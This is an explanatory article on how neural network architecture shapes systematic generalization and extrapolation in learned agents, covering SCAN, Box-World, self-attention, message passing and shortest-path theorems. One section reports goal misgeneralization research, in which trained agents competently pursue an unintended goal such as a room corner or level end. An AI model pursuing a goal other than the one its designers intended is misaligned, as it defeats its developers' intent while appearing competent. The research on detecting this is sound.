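# Architectural inductive biases and systematic generalization in learned agents

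## What are architectural inductive bias and systematic generalization?

An architectural inductive bias is a neural network's tendency to learn some solutions rather than others because of its architecture, not its training data. The architecture includes which parts connect, which parts share weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and how the network combines information. Systematic generalization is the ability to correctly handle new combinations or larger arrangements of familiar parts, as when someone who has stacked three blocks goes on to stack five. Learned agents are programs that learn to act in a game, a simulated room or a robot's body. To study how architecture affects their systematic generalization, researchers train agents with different architectures in small or narrow environments, then compare what they do in larger or less familiar ones.

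### Agents, levels and tests

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At every step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a screen, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy, here a neural network, maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over an episode. Some policies use only the current observation, while others also keep a memory of earlier ones. The problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of sets of states and actions, a reward function, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states.

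Much of the older work trained and scored an agent in the same environment, where memorizing could be enough. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes generalization using a version of the formalism with an added context, such as a level number or a friction coefficient. The context stays fixed within an episode and determines everything about the level except the available actions. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, and a zero-shot test allows no further training on the test set. In Procgen, a widely used suite of arcade-style games with generated levels, the standard protocol trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then scores it on the full distribution of levels.

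That is a fairly mild test, since the 200 levels are a random sample from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses levels of a different range or kind. Researchers often report the generalization gap, which is the average return in training levels minus the average return in test levels. The gap is misleading on its own because a random policy does equally badly in both and so has a gap of about zero.

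### Inductive bias and its sources

Training data do not settle what a network should do on other inputs. Many functions fit any finite set of examples and disagree everywhere else, so something besides the examples has to pick one. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, give a stricter form, also after Mitchell. Let $D$ be the training data, $x$ a new input and $A(x,D)$ the prediction that a learning algorithm makes for it. The inductive bias of the algorithm is a minimal set of assumptions $B$ such that, for every $x$,

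$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x,D)$$

In words, the prediction follows deductively from the data and $B$ together. Suppose someone fits a straight line to ten points and reads off a value far to the right of them. The points imply that value when combined with the assumption of a line and a rule for choosing the best one, but not on their own. Whether the value is correct depends on whether the relationship is still linear that far out, and a badly matched bias makes predictions worse.

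Architecture is only one source of such assumptions. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) list the input encoding, the error measure and the training algorithm as others, and study one more, the weights from which training starts. Encoding matters because the same object can reach a network as four bits (red or blue, square or triangle, and so on) or as a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and a regularity that is obvious in one form may be hard to extract from the other. Initial weights can also have a large effect. Bencomo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by McCoy and others in which a network that started from weights tuned on related tasks learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, whereas the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. So a comparison between two agents isolates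 architecture only if the experimenters have held all the other sources equal, which is hard to do.

### The building blocks

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) offers a useful way to compare architectures. For each component, it identifies the entities (the items the network computes over), which entities interact, and where the network reuses the same weights.

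A multilayer perceptron is a stack of fully connected layers. Every input number can influence every output number through its own weight, which the network doesn't reuse anywhere else. This is about as weak a relational bias as a network can have. Battaglia and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task of finding the centre of mass of $n$ planets. The answer doesn't depend on the order in which the planets are listed, but a perceptron that has learned the answer for one ordering need not give it for another, and there are $n!$ orderings. The input also has a fixed length, so a perceptron built for a room of 12 by 12 cells cannot process a larger room.

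A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every location in an image. This design assumes that nearby parts of an image are more directly related than distant ones, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Shifting a layer's input also shifts its output, a property called translation equivariance. Each layer widens the region of the image that a unit depends on, so distant parts interact only after several layers.

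A recurrent network applies the same function at every time step, much as a convolution applies the same filter at every position in space. The function takes the current input and the hidden state from the previous step, so the result depends on the order of the inputs. Everything the network retains about the past has to fit into that hidden state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that regulate what enters and leaves the state.

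Message passing works on a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Imagine balls connected by springs, with a node for each ball and an edge for each spring. One learned function computes a message for every edge, perhaps the force along the spring. Each node then adds up the messages that arrive, and another learned function combines the sum with the node's old description to give a new one. In the notation of Mijangos and colleagues,

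$$h_v = \phi\Big(x_v, \bigoplus_{u \in \mathcal{N}_v} \psi(x_v, x_u)\Big)$$

where $x_v$ describes node $v$, $\mathcal{N}_v$ is the set of its neighbours, $\psi$ produces the messages, $\bigoplus$ pools them in a way that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and $\phi$ produces the updated description $h_v$. The network uses one $\psi$ and one $\phi$ throughout, so it can run unchanged on a graph with more balls or a different pattern of springs. The designer, or whatever process builds the graph, supplies the knowledge of who interacts with whom.

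Self-attention leaves that last part to learning. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the standard formula, which Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply to the entities in an agent's observation:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Suppose there are $N$ entities, each described by a vector. The network uses learned projections to compute a query, a key and a value vector from each one. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these with one row per entity, and $K^T$ is $K$ with rows and columns exchanged. The product $QK^T$ is an $N$ by $N$ table of scores, where the score in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of entity $i$'s query with entity $j$'s key. Dot products tend to grow with $d$, the number of entries in a key vector, and large scores push the softmax into a range where training signals become tiny,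 so the formula divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax then replaces each score $s_j$ in a row with $e^{s_j}/\sum_l e^{s_l}$, which turns the row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by $V$ gives each entity a weighted average of all the values, and these averages are the rows of $A$. Networks usually run several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

Mijangos and colleagues show that self-attention is message passing on a graph where every entity is connected to every other. Reordering the entities reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. A network that uses position must therefore get it from the input or from a restriction on the connections. Masked attention imposes an order by letting each entity draw only on itself and earlier ones.

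An agent that receives pixels must first extract entities from them. As a shortcut, Zambaldi and colleagues use a small convolutional network to turn the image into a grid of cells, attach x and y coordinates to each cell, and treat every cell as an entity, whether or not it contains anything. Slot-based networks are instead designed to learn one vector per object.

### From the systematicity debate to relational networks

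The dispute over whether networks can recombine what they know predates the agents above. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the human mind could not be a neural network of the kind then under discussion. Their main premise is that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily have such gaps, because any page can be learned without the rest. They held that the only available explanation for systematicity is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. As they described them, the networks of the day had associations between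 units but no such parts.

One of their examples, about encoding, still applies. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves the girl with two primitive features, "John-as-lover" and "girl-as-loved". "John-as-lover" is then no more related to "John-as-loved" than to "has-a-handle", so the encoding does not explain why anyone who can represent John as lover can also represent him as loved. They accepted that a network might implement a symbol system, but objected to networks as a rival account of thought. Their argument is about what explains a regularity in human thought, and it does not prove that a trained network must fail on new combinations.

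Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, measured how systematically recurrent networks generalize. Their data set, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in a toy language of 13 words. Each command is paired with a sequence of actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. They trained 180 network configurations, with and without attention, five times each. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best configuration got 99.8% of the test commands right. When they trained on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In another test, they trained the networks on one command only by itself, along with every combination of the others, and then tested them on combinations that included that command. The best score was 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump".

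The contrast between those two commands is the most informative result, because both require the same logical step but their training statistics differ. Left turns occur in the action sequences of many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jump action occurs only with the bare command "jump". Adding combined "jump" commands to the training data reduced the failure. With 8 of them, the score on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Lake and Baroni point out that a learner that had found the rule would not have needed 32 examples, but the improvement also shows that a modest change in data can have a large effect with the architecture held fixed.

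*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, and mentions a 2018 study by Liska and others in which a small number of recurrent networks, identical except for their initial weights, did behave compositionally. Lake and Baroni had by then criticized their own first findings. In a follow-up with Loula, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), they built tests in which the networks already knew every word from varied contexts, and found considerably more generalization, though still nothing they would call systematic. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their errors showed no pattern suggesting they had mastered any of the rules.

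Battaglia and colleagues agreed with the critics that generalizing to new combinations requires structured representations, but rejected the idea that structure has to come at the expense of learning. They proposed building in entities and relations, as message passing does, and learning everything else. Part of the argument for this approach is that a network that applies one function to every node and edge can reuse it on graphs of any size and shape. This is true by construction, but whether the network gives the right answer on those graphs depends on what the function has learned.

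Some evidence suggests that structure of this kind isn't the only route to systematic generalization. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that suitable training across many related tasks gave networks human-like skill at handling new combinations. Bencomo and colleagues present this result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Four ways a test can differ from training

Situations can be "different from training" in several ways, which place different demands on an agent. Box-World, a gridworld that Zambaldi and colleagues designed, illustrates them. The agent moves around a 12-by-12-pixel room with coloured keys and locked boxes. A key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains the goal, a white gem. Opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. In training, the path to the gem runs through one to four boxes.

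A test of size extrapolation keeps the parts familiar and increases only their number. For example, Zambaldi and colleagues tested agents on levels whose solution runs through 6, 8 or 10 boxes. Kirk and colleagues call this productivity, a term from linguistics.

A test can also keep the size the same and change the combinations. In Zambaldi and colleagues' training levels, certain pairings of key and lock appeared only on dead-end branches, never on the way to the gem. In the test levels, the agent had to use those pairings. Kirk and colleagues call this systematicity, in which every factor takes a value that occurred in training, but the values occur together for the first time.

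The remaining two kinds were not part of the Box-World experiments, but they are easy to build. One could change the colour of the floor, or put all the objects in the right half of the room when training used only the left half. The solution stays the same, and the agent must either ignore the change or shift its behaviour to match. Which such changes an agent can handle depends closely on the invariances and equivariances of its network.

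Finally, suppose the box with the gem was in the top right corner in every training level, so "go for the gem" and "go for the corner" led to the same moves. In a new level, the gem is elsewhere and an ordinary box is in the corner. This is another change of position, but it also means the corner is no longer a reliable cue to the goal. An agent that still goes to the corner is therefore pursuing a different goal from one that goes to the gem.

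An agent's success at one kind of shift is poor evidence that it will succeed at another. Kirk and colleagues roughly rank the shifts by difficulty. New combinations of familiar values are the easiest, values beyond the training range are harder, and unfamiliar values of a factor with no natural order, such as a new type of object, are the hardest. They expect standard methods to fail at extrapolation and name strong inductive biases as one possible remedy. However, their ranking concerns only how well an agent performs, which is only part of what matters in the last version of Box-World.

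### Why competence and goal can part ways

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one, from capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible there. For example, an agent that has learned to head for the corner of a room might cross an altered version of the room without a mistake, open the right locks in the right order, and finish at the wrong box.

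An agent's skills can generalize when its goal does not, because training puts more pressure on the skills. A red key opens a red lock in every level, and an agent that gets this wrong loses reward at once, so a varied set of levels forces the skill to be general. But the gem and the corner earn identical reward as goals in every training level, so further training on the same levels cannot distinguish them. The inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm then determine which goal the agent acquires. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be whichever is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or brings reward more often. Architecture might therefore, in principle, influence which goal an agent pursues as well as how well its skills generalize.

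A small gridworld, where the start and the goal each have a fixed place in training, illustrates the difference between competently pursuing the wrong goal and simply failing. If the goal moves, a policy that learned the wrong goal walks efficiently to the old location. If the start moves, a policy that memorized a route gets stuck. To make "competent" precise, researchers compared how likely each path would be if it came from a goal-seeking agent and if it came from a policy without a goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that the walk to the old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the stuck policy. This calculation is feasible only in very small environments, and it checks a definition without measuring how often trained networks go wrong in this way. Trained networks also pursue the wrong goal in larger games, and changing the training data can correct this. In the platform game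 CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

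## How can architecture determine behaviour on unseen inputs?

An architecture can determine what a network does on unfamiliar inputs in two well-understood ways. Some architectures have a built-in symmetry, so the network's output for one input determines its outputs for many others. Others build the hard step of an algorithm into their structure, so the network only has to learn a simple function. Both matter mainly because the training data usually aren't enough to determine the right rule.

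### Two rules that fit the same data

Consider the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial:

$$\sin x \approx x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

The sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial around zero differ by less than 0.01 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $3\pi$ the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 800. Someone with a few noisy measurements from between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ cannot tell which curve produced them, yet has to pick one to predict values outside that range.

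Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how hard that choice is. Suppose a learner already knows that the data came from one of two processes, and that the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs is at most $\varepsilon$. The learner sees $n$ samples, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and must name the process. Whatever procedure it uses, its chance of being right for the less favourable of the two processes is at most

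$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, treat the $n$ measurements as one point in $n$-dimensional space. The noise scatters this point around one of two centres, which lie roughly $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart at most. The best possible procedure picks the nearer centre, and it fails when the noise carries the point more than halfway towards the other.

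With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the ratio $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/\sigma$ is $\sqrt{n}/100$. For 100 samples the ceiling is 52%, barely above chance. The ratio reaches 1 at 10,000 samples, where the ceiling is still only about 69%. With a million samples the ceiling is so close to 100% that the bound is no longer a real limit. The data therefore start to separate the candidates at roughly 10,000 samples, though there is no sharp threshold. Holding back part of the training range for validation doesn't get around the bound, because that procedure also uses only data from inside the range.

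More or cleaner data would remove this particular obstacle, but in practice the problem remains. Aguilar and colleagues also trained a perceptron with five hidden layers on noise-free samples of the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Its error was 0.3% inside that range and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When the same network was given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. The second network had an easy task because one of its inputs was the answer, but the two networks performed equally well on the training range and differed only in the inputs the designer chose. In a related test, cross-validation had to choose between four such encodings and picked the right one in 81.3% of 300 trials. It was right every time when the validation points lay just beyond the edge of the training range, so a little data from outside the range can be more useful than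 a larger amount from within it.

### Symmetry

If a network has a symmetry, some unseen cases are settled exactly. Suppose a network applies the same function $\phi$ to each of $N$ entities, adds up the results and passes the total to a second function $\rho$:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i)\Big)$$

Listing the entities in a different order only reorders the terms of the sum, so $f$ does not change. This holds for every setting of the weights, including the random initial weights. Since $N$ affects only the number of terms, the same weights can be applied to five entities or five hundred.

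Self-attention takes one more line. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of whatever it multiplies. Reordering the entities turns $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, and the output becomes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{PQK^{T}P^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)PV = P\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)P^{T}PV = PA$$

The first step holds because the softmax acts on each row separately, and reordering the entries in a row reorders the results in the same way. The second holds because $P^{T}P$ is the identity. The outputs are therefore the old outputs in the new order, and pooling them with a sum or a maximum gives an invariant result. If an agent of this kind acts correctly in a room with ten objects listed in one order, it acts correctly for all 3,628,800 possible orders.

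For sets, the restriction rules out little that is useful. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) gives a theorem that every function of a bounded collection of items from a countable domain can take the form of $f$ above. To represent all continuous functions of real numbers, however, the vectors in the sum need at least as many entries as the largest collection has members. A fixed width that is enough for any rule about 10 entities may therefore be too small for some rules about 100.

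For graphs, the restriction limits what a network can compute, because messages carry no record of which node sent them. Six identical nodes, for example, can be connected in one ring or in two separate triangles. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours identical to itself, so all the nodes have the same description after any number of rounds, and a message-passing network gives both graphs the same output. If the nodes were junctions in a maze, the network could not determine whether the maze was in one piece. Jegelka lists other properties that such networks cannot determine, including a graph's diameter and its total number of cycles. Giving the nodes distinct labels removes many of these limits but may break the symmetry.

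The symmetry also relates only inputs of the same size. It relates different orderings of five entities, for example, but doesn't relate an input of five entities to one of five hundred. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap by treating one set of weights as a sequence of functions, one for each input size. It shows that performance carries over between sizes if the functions are compatible and continuous. Compatible functions give the same output for a small and a large input that count as the same problem. Continuous functions give similar outputs for similar inputs, even when the inputs differ in size.

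Whether two inputs count as the same problem depends on the task. Adding empty entries to a list leaves the sum unchanged but lowers the mean. Duplicating every entry doubles the sum and leaves the mean unchanged. An agent judging whether a bridge can carry a load needs the sum, while one judging the typical weight of a crate needs the mean. If every training room has about the same number of objects, the wrong choice may cause no trouble in training.

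Suppose the training rooms contain between 5 and 10 objects and each adds about 1 to the sum. The function $\rho$ is then trained only on totals between about 5 and 10, but in a room with 100 objects it receives about 100. The network can accept an input of any size, but the symmetry doesn't determine $\rho(100)$. The output depends on how $\rho$, usually an ordinary perceptron, extrapolates beyond its training range. Averaging instead of summing keeps the input to $\rho$ within that range. Attention is a form of averaging, though its weights become more spread out as the number of entities grows.

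### Perceptrons continue in straight lines

Most perceptrons use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$ for an input $x$, with learned weights $w$ and $b$. Along a ray from the origin in direction $v$, the input is $x = tv$, and the quantity inside the maximum is $t(w \cdot v) + b$. Beyond some distance, the sign of this quantity stops changing, so the unit either outputs zero or changes linearly with $t$. Once this is true of every unit, the network's output is a linear function of $t$.

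That argument shows only that the line appears eventually, which might be a very long way out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove something stronger for two-layer ReLU networks in an idealized limit of infinite width and very small training steps. For any step $h$ along the direction $v$,

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

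where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction, and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary finite networks of various depths and widths, the outputs straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Linear fits to them always had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

A ReLU perceptron that learns $x^2$ on inputs from $-3$ to $3$ will follow the curve there and then continue at roughly the slope it had at the edge. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Exactness at Inference*, with a continuation of about $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ that gives 27 instead of 36, which may be tolerable. They also trained a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLUs that is common in transformers. At $x = 200$ it output about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

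The same tendency helps when the correct continuation is a straight line. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can learn $|x|$ and continue it correctly. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, a perceptron given enough data recovers a linear function everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training, or when one was constant. An agent that had only met objects on its right would be missing half of the directions, and might get even a linear rule wrong on the left.

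*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) analyses layer normalization, which rescales the activations of a layer to a standard mean and spread. In an infinitely wide network, a single such layer keeps the trained network's output bounded at any distance from the data, whatever the training set. Rocha and colleagues also cite a study by Kang and others, who found on eight datasets that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. Many agents use normalization, so unbounded growth does not describe their behaviour. A bounded output is better for a robot's motors, but it can still be incorrect.

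### Leaving only a straight line to learn

If perceptrons extrapolate reliably only on linear functions, another part of the network has to supply the nonlinearity. Xu and colleagues propose that a network extrapolates well when its fixed architecture contains the nonlinear steps of the task and its perceptrons have only linear steps to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment.

Their main example is finding the shortest path from a source to every other node of a graph whose edges have lengths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, keeps a current best distance for every node and repeatedly applies the update

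$$d_k(u) = \min_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \big[ d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \big]$$

Here $d_k(u)$ is the length of the shortest route from the source to $u$ with at most $k$ edges, $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge between $v$ and $u$, and $u$ counts as its own neighbour at distance zero. A message-passing network that pools its messages with a minimum has almost the same update:

$$h_u^{(k)} = \min_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \text{MLP}^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, w(v,u)\big)$$

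An example graph has a source S and three other nodes, A, B and C. The edge lengths are 4 for S–A, 1 for S–B, 2 for B–A, 1 for A–C and 6 for B–C. Every node except the source starts with the value 100, which means "not reached yet".

| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 100 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |

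In round 1, A and B get their direct distances from S, which are 4 and 1. In round 2, A's distance drops to $1 + 2 = 3$ through B. C's distance becomes 5, the smaller of $4 + 1$ through A and $1 + 6$ through B. This uses A's old distance, so C reaches its true distance of 4, along the route S–B–A–C, in round 3. The distances don't change in later rounds.

Each entry in the table is the minimum of a set of sums. The minimum is built into the network, so the perceptron only has to learn to add $h_v$ and $w(v,u)$, which is a linear function. If it gets $4 + 1$ right because it has learned this function, it will also get $4{,}000 + 1{,}000$ right.

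Finding the smaller of 5 and 7 is harder for a network that pools with a sum. It needs a formula such as $-\ln(e^{-5} + e^{-7})$, which is about 4.87. Perceptrons can approximate the exponential and the logarithm within the training range, but outside it they continue in straight lines, so the approximation fails. As expected, when Xu and colleagues tested on graphs with new sizes, shapes and edge lengths, pooling with the minimum was clearly better than pooling with a sum. The difference was much smaller within the training distribution.

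The training graphs also mattered. On the shortest-path task, errors were lowest with graphs of medium density and higher with very sparse or very dense ones. On another task, finding the largest number of edges at any node, a network with a built-in maximum extrapolated well from trees and general random graphs but less well from rings and ladders, where the number of edges per node hardly varies. A suitable architecture doesn't help much if the training examples don't determine the linear part.

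The input encoding can supply the nonlinear step instead of the architecture. Xu and colleagues also trained networks to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, where force is a strongly nonlinear function of distance. The networks extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances when each edge's input included the gravitational term, already computed from the bodies' masses and positions. This term added no information, because the masses and positions were already inputs, but it left the network with only linear functions to learn.

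Even an encoding that makes the relationship linear may not be enough for a network to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues predicted planets' orbital periods from orbit size and stellar mass, training on 1,881 close-in planets and testing on 481 more distant ones. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of these quantities, and linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A perceptron given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, compared with 79.0% for one given the raw numbers. The perceptron given logarithms fitted the close-in planets to within 4.4%, but it did not learn the linear relationship that would have extrapolated to the distant ones.

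### A guarantee for graphs of any size

Alignment shows that a network could implement the algorithm, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights that do so, since the same network can represent many other functions. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem with a theorem.

They consider a min-pooling network that should carry out $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford. It has $L$ layers, with $L$ at least $K$, and its perceptrons have $m$ layers each. The training set must include a particular small collection of graphs, most of them simple paths. The loss is the average absolute error in the distances plus a penalty of $\eta$ for every weight that isn't zero. Let $M$ be the total number of reachable nodes in the training set, and suppose that the network's loss is within $\varepsilon$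 of the lowest possible value, where

$$0 < \varepsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

Then on every graph, whatever its size or shape, the network's output $h_v$ for every node $v$ satisfies

$$(1 - M\varepsilon)\, d_K(v) \le h_v \le (1 + M\varepsilon)\, d_K(v)$$

The only restriction on the graphs is that the starting value for unreached nodes, 100 in the example above, must exceed the sum of all the edge lengths.

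The proof depends on counting weights. A network needs only $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights to run $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford perfectly, and Nerem and colleagues chose the training graphs so that no network with fewer can fit them all closely. A network close to the minimum loss therefore has no nonzero weights beyond that number, and each of its rounds reduces to adding a multiple of the edge length, taking the minimum and rescaling. The training paths then force the multiples to values that reproduce Bellman-Ford, up to a small error.

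The guarantee covers $d_K$, the shortest distance using at most $K$ edges, which can be longer than the true shortest distance. In the four-node graph, a perfect network with $K = 2$ gives C a distance of 5, but the true shortest distance is 4. Larger graphs tend to have shortest paths with more edges, so although the guarantee holds for graphs of any size, $d_K$ is more likely to differ from the true distance in larger ones. The natural remedy is to run the network again on its own output.

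Nerem and colleagues tried this with a two-round network. They replaced the count of nonzero weights, which gradient descent cannot handle, with the sum of the weights' absolute values. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes the relative error was 0.0035 after one pass and 0.0041 after three. The same architecture without the penalty went from 0.0183 to 0.0951. Rocha and colleagues give a general reason for such growth. If stage $k$ of a computation adds an error $\varepsilon_k$, and stage $j$ can magnify differences in its input by a factor of up to $L_j$, the total error after $n$ stages can be as large as

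$$\sum_{k \le n} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j > k} L_j$$

Only approximate stages add to this sum, and they do so every time they run. This matters for an agent that uses its own predictions as inputs for hundreds of steps.

The comparison also shows that architecture accounts for only part of the result. Both networks had the minimum built in and trained on the same graphs, but on a mixed test set of rings, complete graphs and dense random graphs, the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The penalty is part of the training procedure, so the architecture made the right solution available, and the training objective did much to determine whether the network learned it.

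Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* They need only $K + 1$ training paths, and gradient descent can minimize their penalty directly, but the network must have exactly $K$ layers, and both the strength of the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with $K$. They also prove a broader result for networks that pool with a mean, a minimum, a maximum or a suitably normalized sum. In outline, there is a finite set of training graphs such that every possible graph, however large, is close to one of them under a suitable measure of distance. If the network and the target both change slowly between nearby graphs, a network that is right on the finite set is nearly right on all graphs. Even a huge graph is then effectively within the training range, because it resembles a small one to the network.

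This argument doesn't cover plain sums, because they let a node count its neighbours, and that count has no upper limit, so no finite training set comes close to every case. The source node also needs a mark in the input. Without one, no standard message-passing network can approximate the distances, and in Wittig and colleagues' tests such a network had an error score of about 0.97 on random graphs with 64 nodes. With the mark, the score was about 0.0035 at 64 nodes and 0.0030 at 1,024. Gradient descent worked in these tests, but neither theorem guarantees that it will reach a low enough loss.

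### Exact in one direction and fitted in another

Rocha and colleagues propose a general criterion for all of these cases. They argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only where its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Otherwise, it is an approximation checked in one region and used in another. They add that in networks combining exact and fitted parts, an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on its inference path (the chain of computations that leads to it), but not the limits of components off that path.

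One test of the rule used a function of two coordinates that depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin and equals $1/r^2$. Each network in a rotation-invariant ensemble computed $r$ exactly and passed it to a perceptron, while the networks in a generic ensemble received the plain coordinates. The invariant ensemble's error was 0.046 at angles missing from the training data, compared with 0.049 at familiar ones. The rule predicts this, because a point at a new angle but a familiar distance gives the perceptron a familiar input. At unseen distances the perceptron's input is new, and the invariant ensemble had an error of 4.88, against 2.42 for the generic one.

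Symmetry need not improve extrapolation in other directions, though we can't conclude from one toy function that symmetry makes it worse. People often train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But at unseen distances, the disagreement within the generic ensemble was only 9% of its error, because its members all extrapolated in much the same wrong way.

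Aguilar and colleagues found a similar hazard with encodings: providing only part of the right structure can be worse than providing none. They built a target from four interacting periodic variables and gave the network the exact periodic encoding for only some of them. Its error outside the training range was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for a network with no special encoding.

As a standard for agents, the criterion is stricter than necessary. Rocha and colleagues state that it concerns exactness and that an accurate model can fail it. However, a policy often has to choose only between a few actions, so ranking them correctly is enough. In the four-node graph, an agent travelling from C to S can take a route of length 4 through A or one of length 7 through B. Even if both of its estimates were wrong by 20%, it would still take the shorter route. Approximation errors change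 what the agent does only when the alternatives are close or the errors have accumulated over many steps. A designer can see where errors can enter by inspecting the inference path, but needs an experiment to find out whether they change the agent's actions.

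## Does attention over entities help agents in larger or recombined environments?

Attention over entities has helped agents in several larger or recombined environments, most of all in Box-World. However, much of the benefit seems to come from applying the same weights to every entity, which simpler networks also do. Many of the comparisons are also with a network that had not learned the training task well.

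### The Box-World experiment

A box in Box-World is a pair of adjacent coloured pixels. The right pixel is the lock, and the left one is the content, either a key or the gem. The agent walks over a loose key to pick it up and over a matching lock to open it. Opening a box on the path to the gem earns 1 point, and collecting the gem earns 10. Opening a wrong box loses 1 point and ends the level. The generator places everything at random, so an agent almost never sees the same level twice.

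Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents on levels with one to four boxes on the path and up to four dead-end branches. The branches were one box long in one version of the task and three in another. The levels are hard because a key may fit two locks, only one of which leads towards the gem. A random policy solves 2.3% of one-box levels and practically no four-box levels.

In the relational agent, convolutional layers produce a set of cells, and a stack of self-attention blocks with shared weights updates them. In each block, a small perceptron processes the output of attention, and the network adds the result to the cell's old description. After the last block, the network takes the maximum of each feature over all cells to form a single vector, which four fully connected layers turn into probabilities for the four moves.

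The control agent has the same design, except that three to six convolutional blocks replace the attention blocks. Each block contains two convolutions with 3-by-3 kernels, so six blocks can carry information 12 cells, which is enough to cross the room. The control can connect a key to a distant lock, but only by relaying the colour through the cells in between.

| Levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
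|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
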